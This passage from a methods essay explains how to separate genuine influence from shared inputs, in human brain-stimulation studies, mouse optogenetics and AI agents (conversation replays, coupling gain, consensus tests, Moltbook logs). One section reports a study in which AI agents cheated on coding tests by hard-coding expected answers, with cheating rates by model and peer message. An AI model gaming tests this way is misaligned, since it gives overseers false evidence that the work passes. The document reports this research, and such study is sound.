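However, this comparison can't rule out that each person simply followed the current. Suppose the current makes people tap at its peaks, which come every 50 milliseconds. With in-phase currents, partners who would otherwise tap 10 milliseconds apart may now tap on the same peak. With anti-phase currents, the partners' nearest peaks are 25 milliseconds apart. But pseudo-pairs' taps were spread almost at random over the half-second between taps, so they would average 125 milliseconds apart with either kind of stimulation,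 and the comparison would show no effect. Novembre and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that in-phase currents may have aligned the moments when the two motor cortices were most ready to act.

Other experiments with people have given mixed results. Pan, Novembre and colleagues (2020), in *Dual brain stimulation enhances interpersonal learning through spontaneous movement synchrony*, stimulated the brains of 24 instructor-learner pairs while the instructor taught the learner songs. Judges rated the learners' intonation at 4.17 out of 7 with in-phase stimulation at 6 hertz, compared with 3.46 with sham stimulation. The other five ratings, including overall performance, did not improve significantly. The reported intonation result compares in-phase stimulation with sham, not with anti-phase stimulation, so the current may have helped regardless of its phase.

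Szymanski, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *Hyper-Transcranial Alternating Current Stimulation*, tried to improve joint drumming in 38 pairs. According to the review *Motor Learning Based on Oscillatory Brain Activity Using Transcranial Alternating Current Stimulation*, the stimulation made the drumming worse. It made no difference when participants drummed separately to a metronome. The frequency or position of the current may have been unsuitable. *Interpersonal neural synchrony and mental disorders* points out that three of these dual-stimulation studies did not measure synchrony between the brains. They therefore can't confirm that the stimulation changed that synchrony as intended.

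### Matching light pulses in mice

Researchers can control neural activity more directly in mice. Yang, Wu, Vázquez-Guardado and colleagues (2021), in *Wireless multilateral devices for optogenetic studies of individual and social behaviors*, made neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex sensitive to light and implanted tiny wireless lights. In synchronized pairs, both mice received steady pulses at 5 hertz. In desynchronized pairs, one mouse received these pulses and the other bursts at 25 hertz.

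| Mice | Number of pairs | Social behaviour, synchronized | Social behaviour, desynchronized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-sensitive neurons | 12 | 46.5% | 25.9% |
| Controls without light-sensitive neurons | 10 | 23.5% | 18.4% |

The difference was significant only in mice with light-sensitive neurons, so light or heat from the lamps can't explain it. But the conditions differ in more than synchrony, because only the desynchronized condition included a mouse that received bursts. Suppose synchrony has no effect, and each mouse given steady pulses adds 23 percentage points to the pair's social behaviour while each mouse given bursts adds 3. Two mice given steady pulses would then reach 46% and a mixed pair 26%, which is close to the observed results.

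A better control would give both mice 5-hertz pulses but delay one mouse's pulses by a tenth of a second. Each brain would then receive the same stimulation as in the synchronized condition, and only the timing between brains would differ.

The researchers also put three mice together. The two with matching 5-hertz pulses spent more of their social time with each other than expected by chance, but this could again be because steady pulses make mice more sociable. After ten minutes, the researchers gave the matching pulses to a different pair, but no new preference appeared, perhaps because the earlier one persisted.

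### Does synchrony matter, and does influence pass?

Stimulating two brains in phase gives them a shared input, as a film does for two viewers. Such an experiment can test whether synchrony affects behaviour, but not whether one partner's brain activity affects the other's.

Suppose a loudspeaker plays a beat to two rowers and their boat speeds up. If the beat's only effect on the rowers is to keep them in time, this shows that rowing in time helps, but not whether they follow each other when the loudspeaker is off. Slowing one rower down and seeing whether the other slows too would test that. The rowers might also follow each other closely without the boat going any faster.

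*Sensory multi-brain stimulation enhances dyadic cooperative behavior* (2025) reports that pairs who received shared rhythmic sensory stimulation at 16 and 40 hertz showed more synchrony and cooperation than pairs who received none, and concludes that synchrony drives successful cooperation. But the stimulation may also have made each person more alert, which could improve cooperation by itself. Giving partners the same rhythms out of step would be a fairer control.

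Researchers can run similar experiments with AI agents. Ezaki and colleagues made four agents' choices more alike, without any messages, by giving them the same random code. Researchers could test whether this similarity helps or harms the group by comparing the performance of groups with shared and separate codes. They can also try to change synchrony by removing shared dimensions from a trained agent's hidden state, and then measure behaviour. To test for coupling, however, they have to change something about one agent and measure the other.

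### Replaying a conversation with one changed message

Since researchers can restart AI agents from a saved state, they can also rerun a single turn with a different message:

1. Stop the conversation just before agent B replies, and save everything that could affect the reply, including B's context, files, model version and settings.
2. Write a second version of A's last message that differs in one respect.
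3. Restore the saved state and sample B's reply to the original message many times, with a new random seed each time. Do the same for the changed message.
4. Score the replies without knowing which message produced them, and compare the two sets.

Suppose a seller offers a car for $800. In one version of the message, the seller adds that another buyer is interested. In the other, the seller says that nobody else is. The buyer accepts in 62 of 100 replies to the first version and 41 of 100 replies to the second. The estimated effect is 0.62 − 0.41 = 0.21, and its standard error is

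√(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.41 × 0.59/100) = 0.069.

The 95% interval is 0.21 ± 1.96 × 0.069, or about 0.07 to 0.35. It excludes zero, so the buyer's decision depends on what the seller wrote. If the proportions stayed the same, the interval would run from −0.06 to 0.48 with only 25 replies to each version, and from 0.14 to 0.28 with 400.

This test rules out shared inputs much more directly than re-pairing does. Both sets of replies come from the same weights, instructions and conversation history, so none of these can explain a difference between the sets. The random seeds vary, but they vary in the same way for both messages. The result shows influence only from the seller to the buyer. To test the other direction, the researcher has to change one of the buyer's messages and sample the seller's replies.

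The changed message should be one the seller might plausibly have sent, similar in length and style to the original. Otherwise, the buyer may be reacting to an odd sentence and not to the news about another buyer. A third version that keeps the original meaning but changes the wording is a useful check. If acceptance changes as much with this version, the effect can't be attributed to the meaning.

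The interval above describes one moment in one conversation. Sampling thousands of replies would narrow it but would not show whether the same change matters elsewhere. Suppose the true effect varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 0.20. Testing 20 conversations with 100 replies to each version would estimate the average effect to within about 0.10. Using 1,000 replies to each version would reduce that uncertainty only to about 0.09, so adding conversations would help more.

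### Coupling gain

Dongxu Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, used a similar method to measure how strongly models respond to a neighbour's opinion. An agent with an opinion from 0 to 100 learns that a neighbour holds opinion *v*. Yang varied *v* and recorded the agent's updated opinion, *u*. The coupling gain, *γ*, is the slope of the line that best predicts *u* from *v*.

For example, if the agent answers 44 when the neighbour says 20 and 56 when the neighbour says 80, the gain is (56 − 44)/(80 − 20), or 0.2. A gain of 0 means the agent ignores the neighbour, and a gain of 1 means its opinion moves point for point with the neighbour's. A slope also uses more information than a comparison of two messages, because it can show whether larger changes in the message produce larger changes in the reply.

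The gain was 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 0.28 for Qwen3.7-Max, 0.25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.18 for GPT-5.5 and 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8. Each 95% interval was less than 0.025 wide. Yang also looked for agents that moved away from a hostile neighbour's opinion, but found none in any of the five models.

### Influence from evidence and influence from a peer

A positive gain shows that an agent's answer depends on the neighbour's. The agent may be treating the opinion as useful evidence, or it may be going along with a peer. To separate these explanations, Yang presented the same numbers without attributing them to anyone. DeepSeek's gain was 0.47 for a neighbour's opinion and 0.50 for an impersonal number. Claude's gains were 0.11 and 0.09, respectively. Yang concludes that the gain measures a response to evidence in general, not a specifically social response.

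This control is important, but the agent may not be treating the number as evidence. People's estimates often move towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, and language models may do the same. Researchers could test this by adding a condition in which they tell the agent that the number came from a random number generator. If the gain remained, the agent would not be responding to evidence in any useful sense. The values for a neighbour in this control also differ from the main ones (0.47 compared with 0.43, and 0.11 compared with 0.15), so the gain seems to depend somewhat on the set-up.

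Influence through evidence is still coupling. If one coding agent reports that a test failed and another stops to fix the fault, the message has changed what the second agent does, and the same result in a log file might have had the same effect. Peer influence is the additional change that occurs because another agent supplied the information:

peer influence = effect of the information from an agent − effect of the same information from an impersonal source.

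This difference can be negative, for example when a buyer distrusts a seller who mentions a rival but believes a public record of the rival's bid. The difference can also be hard to measure, because it compares two effects, each with its own sampling error. In the car example, with 100 replies to each of the four messages, the 95% interval for peer influence would extend about 0.19 on either side of the estimate. Narrowing that to 0.03 would take about 4,000 replies to each message.

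### A test for false consensus

A group of agents can also reach the same opinion because each one already leans towards it. Yang's test for this starts groups from different average opinions and examines where they finish. Suppose all agents are equally influential and, in each round, the model's prior answer *p* also pulls on them with strength *η*. If *m*₀ is the group's initial average and *m* its current one, then

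*m*(next) = *γm* + (1 − *γ* − *η*)*m*₀ + *ηp*.

When the average stops changing, *m*(next) = *m*, which gives

*m*(final) = (1 − *κ*)*m*₀ + *κp*, where *κ* = *η*/(1 − *γ*).

For example, if *γ* = 0.4 and *η* = 0.3, *κ* is 0.5, and a group that starts with an average of 20 and has a prior answer of 70 will finish at 45. Plotting final averages against initial averages gives a line with slope 1 − *κ*. A slope near 1 suggests that the agents averaged their opinions, while a slope near 0 suggests that the prior answer determined the outcome.

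On debatable subjects such as remote work and nuclear power, groups of four different models finished close to their initial averages. On the claim that the Earth is flat, Claude and GPT-5.5 groups finished about 46 points lower than they started, DeepSeek groups finished about 18 points lower, and Gemini groups hardly moved.

Opinions about a flat Earth might have clustered near 0 because the scale ends there, so Yang also asked what percentage of the Earth's surface is water, which is about 71. Qwen groups finished near 71 whether they started at 15 or 90, with a slope of 0.00. DeepSeek and Gemini groups had slopes of 1.01. Yang used these results to reinterpret a study by Chuang and colleagues, which had attributed consensus among agents to a general bias towards accurate answers. The results suggest that this bias occurs only in some models and mainly on settled facts.

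The slope has to be read together with the spread of opinions. If every agent ignored the others and kept its initial opinion, the final average would equal the initial one and the slope would be 1, even though the agents did no averaging. A slope of 0 doesn't rule out coupling either, because agents could persuade each other of the right answer. A useful control would be groups of isolated agents that reconsider their opinions without messages. If they also finish near 71, the prior answer is enough to explain the consensus.

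### From one neighbour to a group

An agent's response to one neighbour may be a poor guide to its behaviour in a group. Yang measured a separate group value, which is how far an agent moves when it reads opinions from a group that disagrees with it. This value was 0.22 for Claude and 0.21 for GPT-5.5, but no more than 0.01 for DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen. When six copies of a model held a discussion, the Claude and GPT-5.5 groups nearly agreed, with average final spreads of 3.0 and 4.6 points. The other groups, including DeepSeek's, stayed 59 to 76 points apart, even though DeepSeek had the highest gain with one neighbour.

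Across 15 models, the pairwise and group values had a rank correlation of −0.48 (*p* = 0.07), which is only suggestive evidence of a negative relation. The group value was a better predictor of group behaviour. Across 16 models, its correlation with the final spread was −0.70 (*p* = 0.008), so models with higher group values usually ended closer together. One exception was Mixtral-8x22B, which had a high group value but did not converge.

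Yang argues that the negative relation conflicts with standard opinion models, which add or average neighbours' influences. In these models, an agent that follows one neighbour should also follow several who agree. But the two tests differed in format as well as in the number of neighbours, because the pairwise test used a number and the group test used written opinions. Changing the format alone, by having a single neighbour give a written argument, raised GPT-5.5's gain from 0.18 to 0.35 and lowered DeepSeek's from 0.43 to 0.27, which reversed the order of the two models.

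Format isn't the only factor, because DeepSeek responded to one written argument but hardly at all to written arguments from a group. Claude and GPT-5.5 also responded more to five numerical opinions than to one, with gains of 0.42 and 0.67. To predict a written group discussion, researchers should therefore measure coupling with written messages from a group.

### When one turn does not predict a conversation

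Even an accurate measurement of one turn may not show what happens later. Suppose two agents have opinions of 20 and 80 and a gain of 0.2. After one round, their opinions are 32 and 68, and the gap has fallen from 60 to 36. If each agent continues from its latest opinion, the gap falls by another 40% every round and is below 5 after five rounds. If each instead returns to its original opinion before adjusting to the partner's latest one, the first turn is the same but the gap settles at 40. In Yang's group discussions, Claude and GPT-5.5 agents mostly continued from their latest opinions.

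A large immediate effect can also mostly disappear. In the car example, 62% of buyers accept at once after one message and 41% after the other. Suppose the seller repeats the offer three times to those who refuse, and half of the remaining buyers accept each time. Each repetition halves the difference, which falls from 21 percentage points to 2.6 after the third.

Conversely, a message may matter only later. A warning about a damaged file may not affect an agent's next reply but may prevent a serious mistake twenty turns later, when the agent needs that file. If the agent ends the task before then, the warning has no effect.

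Researchers can look for such effects by continuing both versions of a conversation to the end many times and comparing them at several points. The final difference includes both B's own response to the message and A's reactions to B's changed replies. Researchers can isolate B's response by keeping A's later messages fixed, but this has the usual drawbacks of a recorded partner.

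## Choosing and combining tests for AI agents

AI agents are easier to experiment on than people. A researcher can restart an agent from a saved state, copy it, run the same conversation hundreds of times and log every message. Repeated runs don't tire an agent, and earlier sessions affect it only if its context includes a record of them. Researchers who run the model can also record its hidden states exactly, which they can't do with brain activity.

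Copies of one model are harder to study in another respect, because they have far more in common than two people do. If two copies have identical contexts, they differ only in the random choice of tokens. They may be very similar before they exchange any messages, which leaves little room for influence to make them more similar.

Researchers often can't rerun deployed agents. The agents may have sent emails, changed files or read web pages that have since changed, and the company may have updated or withdrawn the model. Even planned experiments can have gaps in their records. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) used one DeepSeek model name for some of the agents that interacted and another for agents that did not, and did not record the exact versions. A difference between those agents could come from the model rather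 than the interaction.

### One example, five tests

Suppose two copies of a model, A and B, forecast a shop's daily sales for 100 days. Every day they receive the same prompt and sales history. Each writes an estimate, sends it to the other in a note and then commits to a forecast. As in the earlier model of a shared signal, A's estimate is *D* + *P* and B's is *D* + *Q*. *D* is their common response to the prompt and data, and is the same in every run. *P* and *Q* come from their random seeds. All three vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 10 sales and no trend or autocorrelation.

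The agents may use the notes or ignore them, which gives four cases:

- **Shared prompt only.** Both ignore the notes and commit to their own estimates.
- **One-way influence.** B commits to the average of its own estimate and A's. A ignores B's notes.
- **Mutual influence.** Each moves a quarter of the way towards the other's estimate.
- **Shared feedback.** Both ignore the notes, but the sales figures they receive each evening contain random errors. Both agents see the same errors, which differ between runs and shift both forecasts by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 10.

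The results in this table are constructed. They follow from the assumptions above and do not come from an experiment.

| Test | Shared prompt only | One-way influence | Mutual influence | Shared feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw correlation | 0.50, because both respond to the same data | 0.87, because B also moves towards A | 0.85, because each also moves towards the other | 0.67, because both also respond to the same errors |
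| Pseudo-pairs from different runs | 0.50, no surplus, because every run has the same prompt and data | 0.58, a surplus of 0.29, because B followed only the A in its own run | 0.62, a surplus of 0.23, because each followed only its own partner | 0.33, a surplus of 0.33, because each run has its own errors |
| Time shifts | About 0, because the shift misaligns the responses to the data | About 0, because it also misaligns B with A's notes | About 0, because it also misaligns each agent with the other's notes | About 0, because it also misaligns the responses to the errors |
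| Channel removed | 0.50, no change, because neither used the notes | 0.50, a fall, because B no longer sees A's estimate | 0.50, a fall, because neither sees the other's estimate | 0.67, no change, because the errors still reach both |
| Estimate in one note raised by 10 | No effect, because both ignore notes | B's forecast rises by 5, but A's does not respond to B's note, because only B uses notes | The receiver's forecast rises by 2.5 in either direction, because both use notes | No effect, because both ignore notes |

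The raw correlation is almost the same for one-way and mutual influence, and the time-shift test finds a relation in all four cases. The pseudo-pair test correctly finds no surplus when the agents share only a prompt, but it finds the largest surplus with shared feedback, where neither agent affects the other. Only changing a note shows the direction of influence.

Using pseudo-pairs and removing the channel also give different baselines. With mutual influence, pseudo-pairs have a correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.50 for agents without a channel. When agents average their estimates, some of their private noise cancels out, so each forecast follows the common response more closely and becomes more similar to forecasts from all other runs. Pseudo-pairs keep this effect because their members did communicate, though not with each other. The correlation for real pairs is 0.23 higher than for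 pseudo-pairs, which understates the channel's total effect of 0.35.

Changing a note can also miss influence. If the feedback told both agents whether their average forecast had been too high, as in Riedl's guessing game, A could influence B through the feedback, but changing a note would still have no effect. To detect this influence, the researcher would have to change A's forecast, recalculate the feedback and see whether B's next forecast changed.

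### An order of testing

If researchers can rerun the agents and only want to know whether A influences B, they should go straight to changing a message. This works even if the agents show no synchrony. The other tests help to explain a similarity that someone has already observed, and it makes sense to start with those that need the least new data:

1. Compare the real record with time-shifted copies, which requires only one log. A clear difference supports the claim that the two records are related in time.
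2. Re-pair agents across reruns of the same scenario. A surplus supports the claim that something specific to each run made its agents more alike than their common set-up did.
3. Remove the channel, then replace the messages with irrelevant ones. If similarity changes in both tests, the content of the messages probably affected it.
4. Change one message from A and measure B's replies, then do the reverse. An effect supports the claim that this change influenced the receiver in the conversations tested. Effects in both directions show mutual influence.

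Researchers should keep testing after a negative result at one step. The tangram agents showed no surplus over pseudo-pairs, although the guessers clearly depended on their partners' descriptions. Researchers should also look for both increases and decreases in similarity, since the agents that explored a house became less alike when they talked.

### Checking that a message could have an effect

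In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) varied one message across 420 teams. Each team had three agents running on the same model and a scripted fourth member. Each agent had to write code that passed five tests, but one test contradicted the instructions, so an agent could pass all five only by cheating. The scripted member said it had cheated, said it had reported the problem honestly, or said nothing.

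The share of agents that cheated was 62.9% with a silent peer, 66.2% with a cheating peer and 55.7% with an honest one. Because the researchers assigned the messages at random, the agents' common training can't explain these differences. Much of the effect came from DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose cheating rate was 78.3% with a silent peer, 98.3% with a cheating one and 45.0% with an honest one.

All the GPT-5.6 Sol agents cheated whatever the peer did, but none of them had read the peer's message, and most had written the expected answer into their code before the peer posted anything. Their results are therefore no evidence that this model resists peer influence. Claude Opus 5.5 agents never cheated, although almost all of them read the message. When the peer admitted cheating, at least 90% of them mentioned it in their final reports, so the message did change what they wrote.

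A researcher who can choose the outcome after seeing the data could report either influence or none. Ozer and colleagues registered their hypotheses and measures before collecting any data. Researchers who study synchrony should also fix the delay, the network layer and the number of runs in advance.

### The run as the unit of analysis

In the main experiment by Zheng and colleagues, eight copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-122B, in two separate groups with different private briefs, spent 30 rounds discussing how to divide a budget. Before and after the discussion, each agent answered a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget. Summed over five traits, their answers changed by 0.92 points more in one budget scenario and 0.91 more in another than the answers of agents that had the briefs but no discussion.

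Agents can all change more without becoming dependent on each other, so that result doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that interaction breaks the agents' independence. The correlation between agents in the same run is more direct evidence, and it ranged from only −0.08 to 0.13. By the formula used earlier for panels of judges, eight agents with a correlation of 0.13 carry as much information as 4.2 independent ones. With so few runs, these correlations are imprecise, so it is still safest to treat each run as one observation.

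The online seminar study apparently counted related observations as independent, an error that *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls pseudoreplication. Thirty runs of the 100-day forecasting task provide 30 independent observations for comparing conditions, not 3,000. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) follows this principle by running one simulated forum 30 times with different seeds and calculating confidence intervals from those runs.

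The number of runs also limits how small a permutation test's *p*-value can be. Zheng and colleagues compared eight runs with discussion and five without. There are 1,287 ways to assign the two conditions to those 13 runs, so the smallest possible *p*-value is about 0.0008, the value they found in one scenario. In an extra check with three runs in each condition, the smallest possible two-sided *p*-value was 0.10.

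### Showing that coupling is negligible

Zheng and colleagues also had agents write the same amount of text without a partner. This produced about three quarters of the extra change in personality answers. The remaining difference between discussing and writing alone was 0.23 points in one scenario (*p* = 0.14) and 0.20 in the other (*p* = 0.39).

These *p*-values don't show that partners had no effect. The 95% interval for the first difference runs from −0.03 to 0.48, so the partners could account for anything from nothing to about half of the extra change. A claim of no coupling requires an equivalence test. The researcher sets a margin in advance, equal to the smallest effect that would matter, and claims equivalence only if the entire 90% interval lies within that margin of zero. With a margin of 0.25 points, these data would establish neither an effect of partners nor its absence.

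Showing that an effect is small usually takes more data than detecting a large one. Suppose B's forecasts for a given day vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10, and the researcher compares runs using the original note with runs using the changed one. About 63 runs with each note give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 5. If the true effect is zero, the researcher needs about 430 runs with each note for the same chance of showing that it is smaller than 2. Replaying both notes from the same saved states would reduce these numbers, because much of the variation between runs would cancel out.

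### Groups larger than two

A group of 25 agents contains 300 pairs. If none are coupled and a researcher tests each pair at the 5% level, about 15 pairs will appear coupled. A third agent can also make two others appear directly coupled. If A sends the same message to B and C, B and C may synchronize without affecting each other. If A influences B and B influences C, changing A's message will change C's replies even if C never receives anything from A. To find out whether A also affects C directly, the researcher can hold B's messages fixed while changing A's.

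In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) studied how opinions become less diverse in groups of 25 agents. The agents ran on small open models and discussed contested topics for ten rounds. For comparison, the same agents also continued from the same first round while seeing only their own earlier replies. Even in isolation, the variance in their opinions fell by 44% on average. Anyone who compared only the beginning and end of the group discussions would have attributed this loss to interaction.

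The groups ended with less variance than the isolated agents in 98 of 108 comparisons, which suggests that interaction reduced diversity further. However, the 108 group runs were compared with only 36 isolated runs, so the comparisons are not independent. Agents in groups also read much more text, and replacing the other agents' replies with irrelevant text would show how much this matters. The study found one clear difference between types of network, but those networks also gave agents different numbers of neighbours, so either the pattern or the number of connections could be the cause.

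### Moltbook: when only logs exist

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that works much like Reddit, opened in late January 2026. People write the agents' system prompts and can tell them what to post, so two agents may post about the same subject because their owners read the same news. Researchers can download the public posts, but they can't rerun the site or see the system prompts.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to separate human prompting from autonomous activity. The software behind the agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, while a person can prompt an agent at any time. Li calculated each account's coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between its posts divided by their mean. Intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.18, and intervals of 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours give 1.16. Of the 9,838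 accounts with at least five posts, Li classified the 15.3% below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% above 1 as human-influenced. Li could not classify the 82% of all accounts that had fewer than five posts.

Irregular timing does not necessarily mean that a person intervened. If an agent wakes on schedule but posts with probability *p* each time, the coefficient of variation of the intervals between its posts is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts at half of its wake-ups has a coefficient of 0.71, and it would have to post at more than three quarters of them to count as autonomous. If an interruption adds one two-day gap to twenty intervals of four hours, the coefficient is 1.54, which would put an otherwise perfectly regular agent in the human-influenced group.

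Li's main check used a shutdown of the site, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Li reports that human-influenced accounts returned first, but elsewhere states that scheduled agents resumed before their owners did. Li also traced six themes that attracted attention, such as a religion about crustaceans, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. This is weak evidence of human prompting, because if 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, six accounts chosen at random would include no autonomous ones 37% of the time.

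Li's data contain a case of synchrony that probably had a common cause. Four accounts wrote nearly a third of the comments in the initial data, almost all on one day. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li attributes this to automated scripts run by one operator.

Separating out human prompting would still not show whether agents influence each other. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) compared what agents wrote before and after commenting on another agent's post. If the post had a lasting influence, the agent's next 20 posts should resemble it more than the previous 20 did. The baseline was random posts from the same day, much like pseudo-pairs. The study found no clear difference and calls this "interaction without influence".

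That description is too broad, because the study measured only later posts. A relevant comment is evidence that the post influenced the agent. The original post may also have dropped out of the agent's context before the agent wrote anything else. The study did not use an equivalence test, so a small lasting influence remains possible.

*MoltNet* (2026) reports that early hostile posts increase conflict in later replies. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) found that 30% of replies to negative posts or comments were negative, compared with 20% of all comments. The agents may have responded to each other's tone, or a contentious subject may have made all of them more negative.

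Ben chaabane and colleagues also compared the daily sentiment of posts with that of comments. The correlation was almost the same for same-day and next-day comments, which they interpret as a sign that agents respond mainly to the immediate conversation. But gradual changes in topic would also produce similar correlations on both days.

Posts in a community can become more similar without any member changing. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied 42 Moltbook forums over 18 weeks. Posts became significantly more similar in 12 forums and less similar in 8. In the forums that converged, agents that stayed for at least ten weeks did not significantly converge with each other. Newcomers' first posts had an average similarity of 0.47 to their chosen forum and 0.34 to another forum chosen at random. The researchers conclude that forums attract and keep agents that already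 fit in.

The results for long-term members support this explanation, but those for newcomers are ambiguous. A language model can adapt to a text as soon as it reads it, so if a new agent reads several forum posts before writing, its first post may already reflect their influence. Comparing that post with something the agent wrote before seeing the forum would help distinguish the two explanations.

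### Contagion or similarity?

In research on social networks, contagion means that one person's behaviour influences another's, and homophily means that similar people tend to form ties. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, by Shalizi and Thomas (2010), proves that researchers generally can't separate the two using observational data if an unmeasured trait affects people's ties as well as their behaviour.

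Let *X*ᵢ and *X*ⱼ be the traits of agents *i* and *j*, *Y*ᵢ and *Y*ⱼ what they write, and *A* whether *i* replies to *j*. The traits then connect *j*'s earlier post to *i*'s later one even without influence:

*Y*ⱼ(earlier) ← *X*ⱼ → *A* ← *X*ᵢ → *Y*ᵢ(later).

The traits *X*ᵢ and *X*ⱼ may be unrelated across all pairs of agents. But a researcher who examines only replies selects pairs with similar traits, so agent *j*'s post helps predict *i*'s trait and therefore what *i* will write. Controlling for *i*'s earlier posts doesn't solve the problem, because they reveal the trait only imperfectly.

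For example, suppose half of all agents have combative system prompts and write hostile messages 60% of the time, while the rest do so 20% of the time. Nine replies in ten go to an agent of the same type, and nobody's tone affects anyone else's. Hostile messages will still get hostile replies 48% of the time, compared with 35% for other messages. The difference would disappear if we compared only agents of the same type, but the public data do not include the system prompts that define the types.

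Some researchers had hoped to identify contagion from one-sided friendships. They reasoned that if Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, Joey should influence Ian more than Ian influences Joey. Shalizi and Thomas simulated networks of 400 people with no influence between them. In about 77% of 5,000 simulations, the estimated effect of named friends on the people who named them was still larger than the effect in the other direction, because the two groups differed systematically in their traits.

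Researchers can partly separate contagion from other causes in several ways. One is to split the network into random halves many times and test whether the past behavior of one half helps predict the present behavior of the other. This avoids selecting linked pairs, but it has little statistical power. On Moltbook, a news story or a model update could also affect both halves and create a relation without contagion, an example of what *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls environmental confounding. Researchers can also control for clusters of closely linked agents, which may reduce the effect of hidden traits but usually won't eliminate it. A third option is to simulate a network with every plausible process except influence and check whether it reproduces the data.

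Moltbook's operator could run a more decisive test by randomly hiding some posts from some agents' feeds. Li found that about 86% of first contacts between agents occurred through new posts, so the feed probably determines much of what agents read. Because the hiding would be random, differences between what agents wrote after seeing a post and what other agents wrote when it was hidden from them would show the post's effect.

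Without an experiment of this kind, researchers can't tell from public logs how much of the similarity between agents comes from influence and how much from their system prompts, training or owners. Millions more posts would make the correlations more precise but wouldn't reveal their cause. The same limit applies to a single past exchange between two deployed agents if nobody saved the second agent's state or the model is no longer available, because researchers can't measure how it would have replied to a different message.
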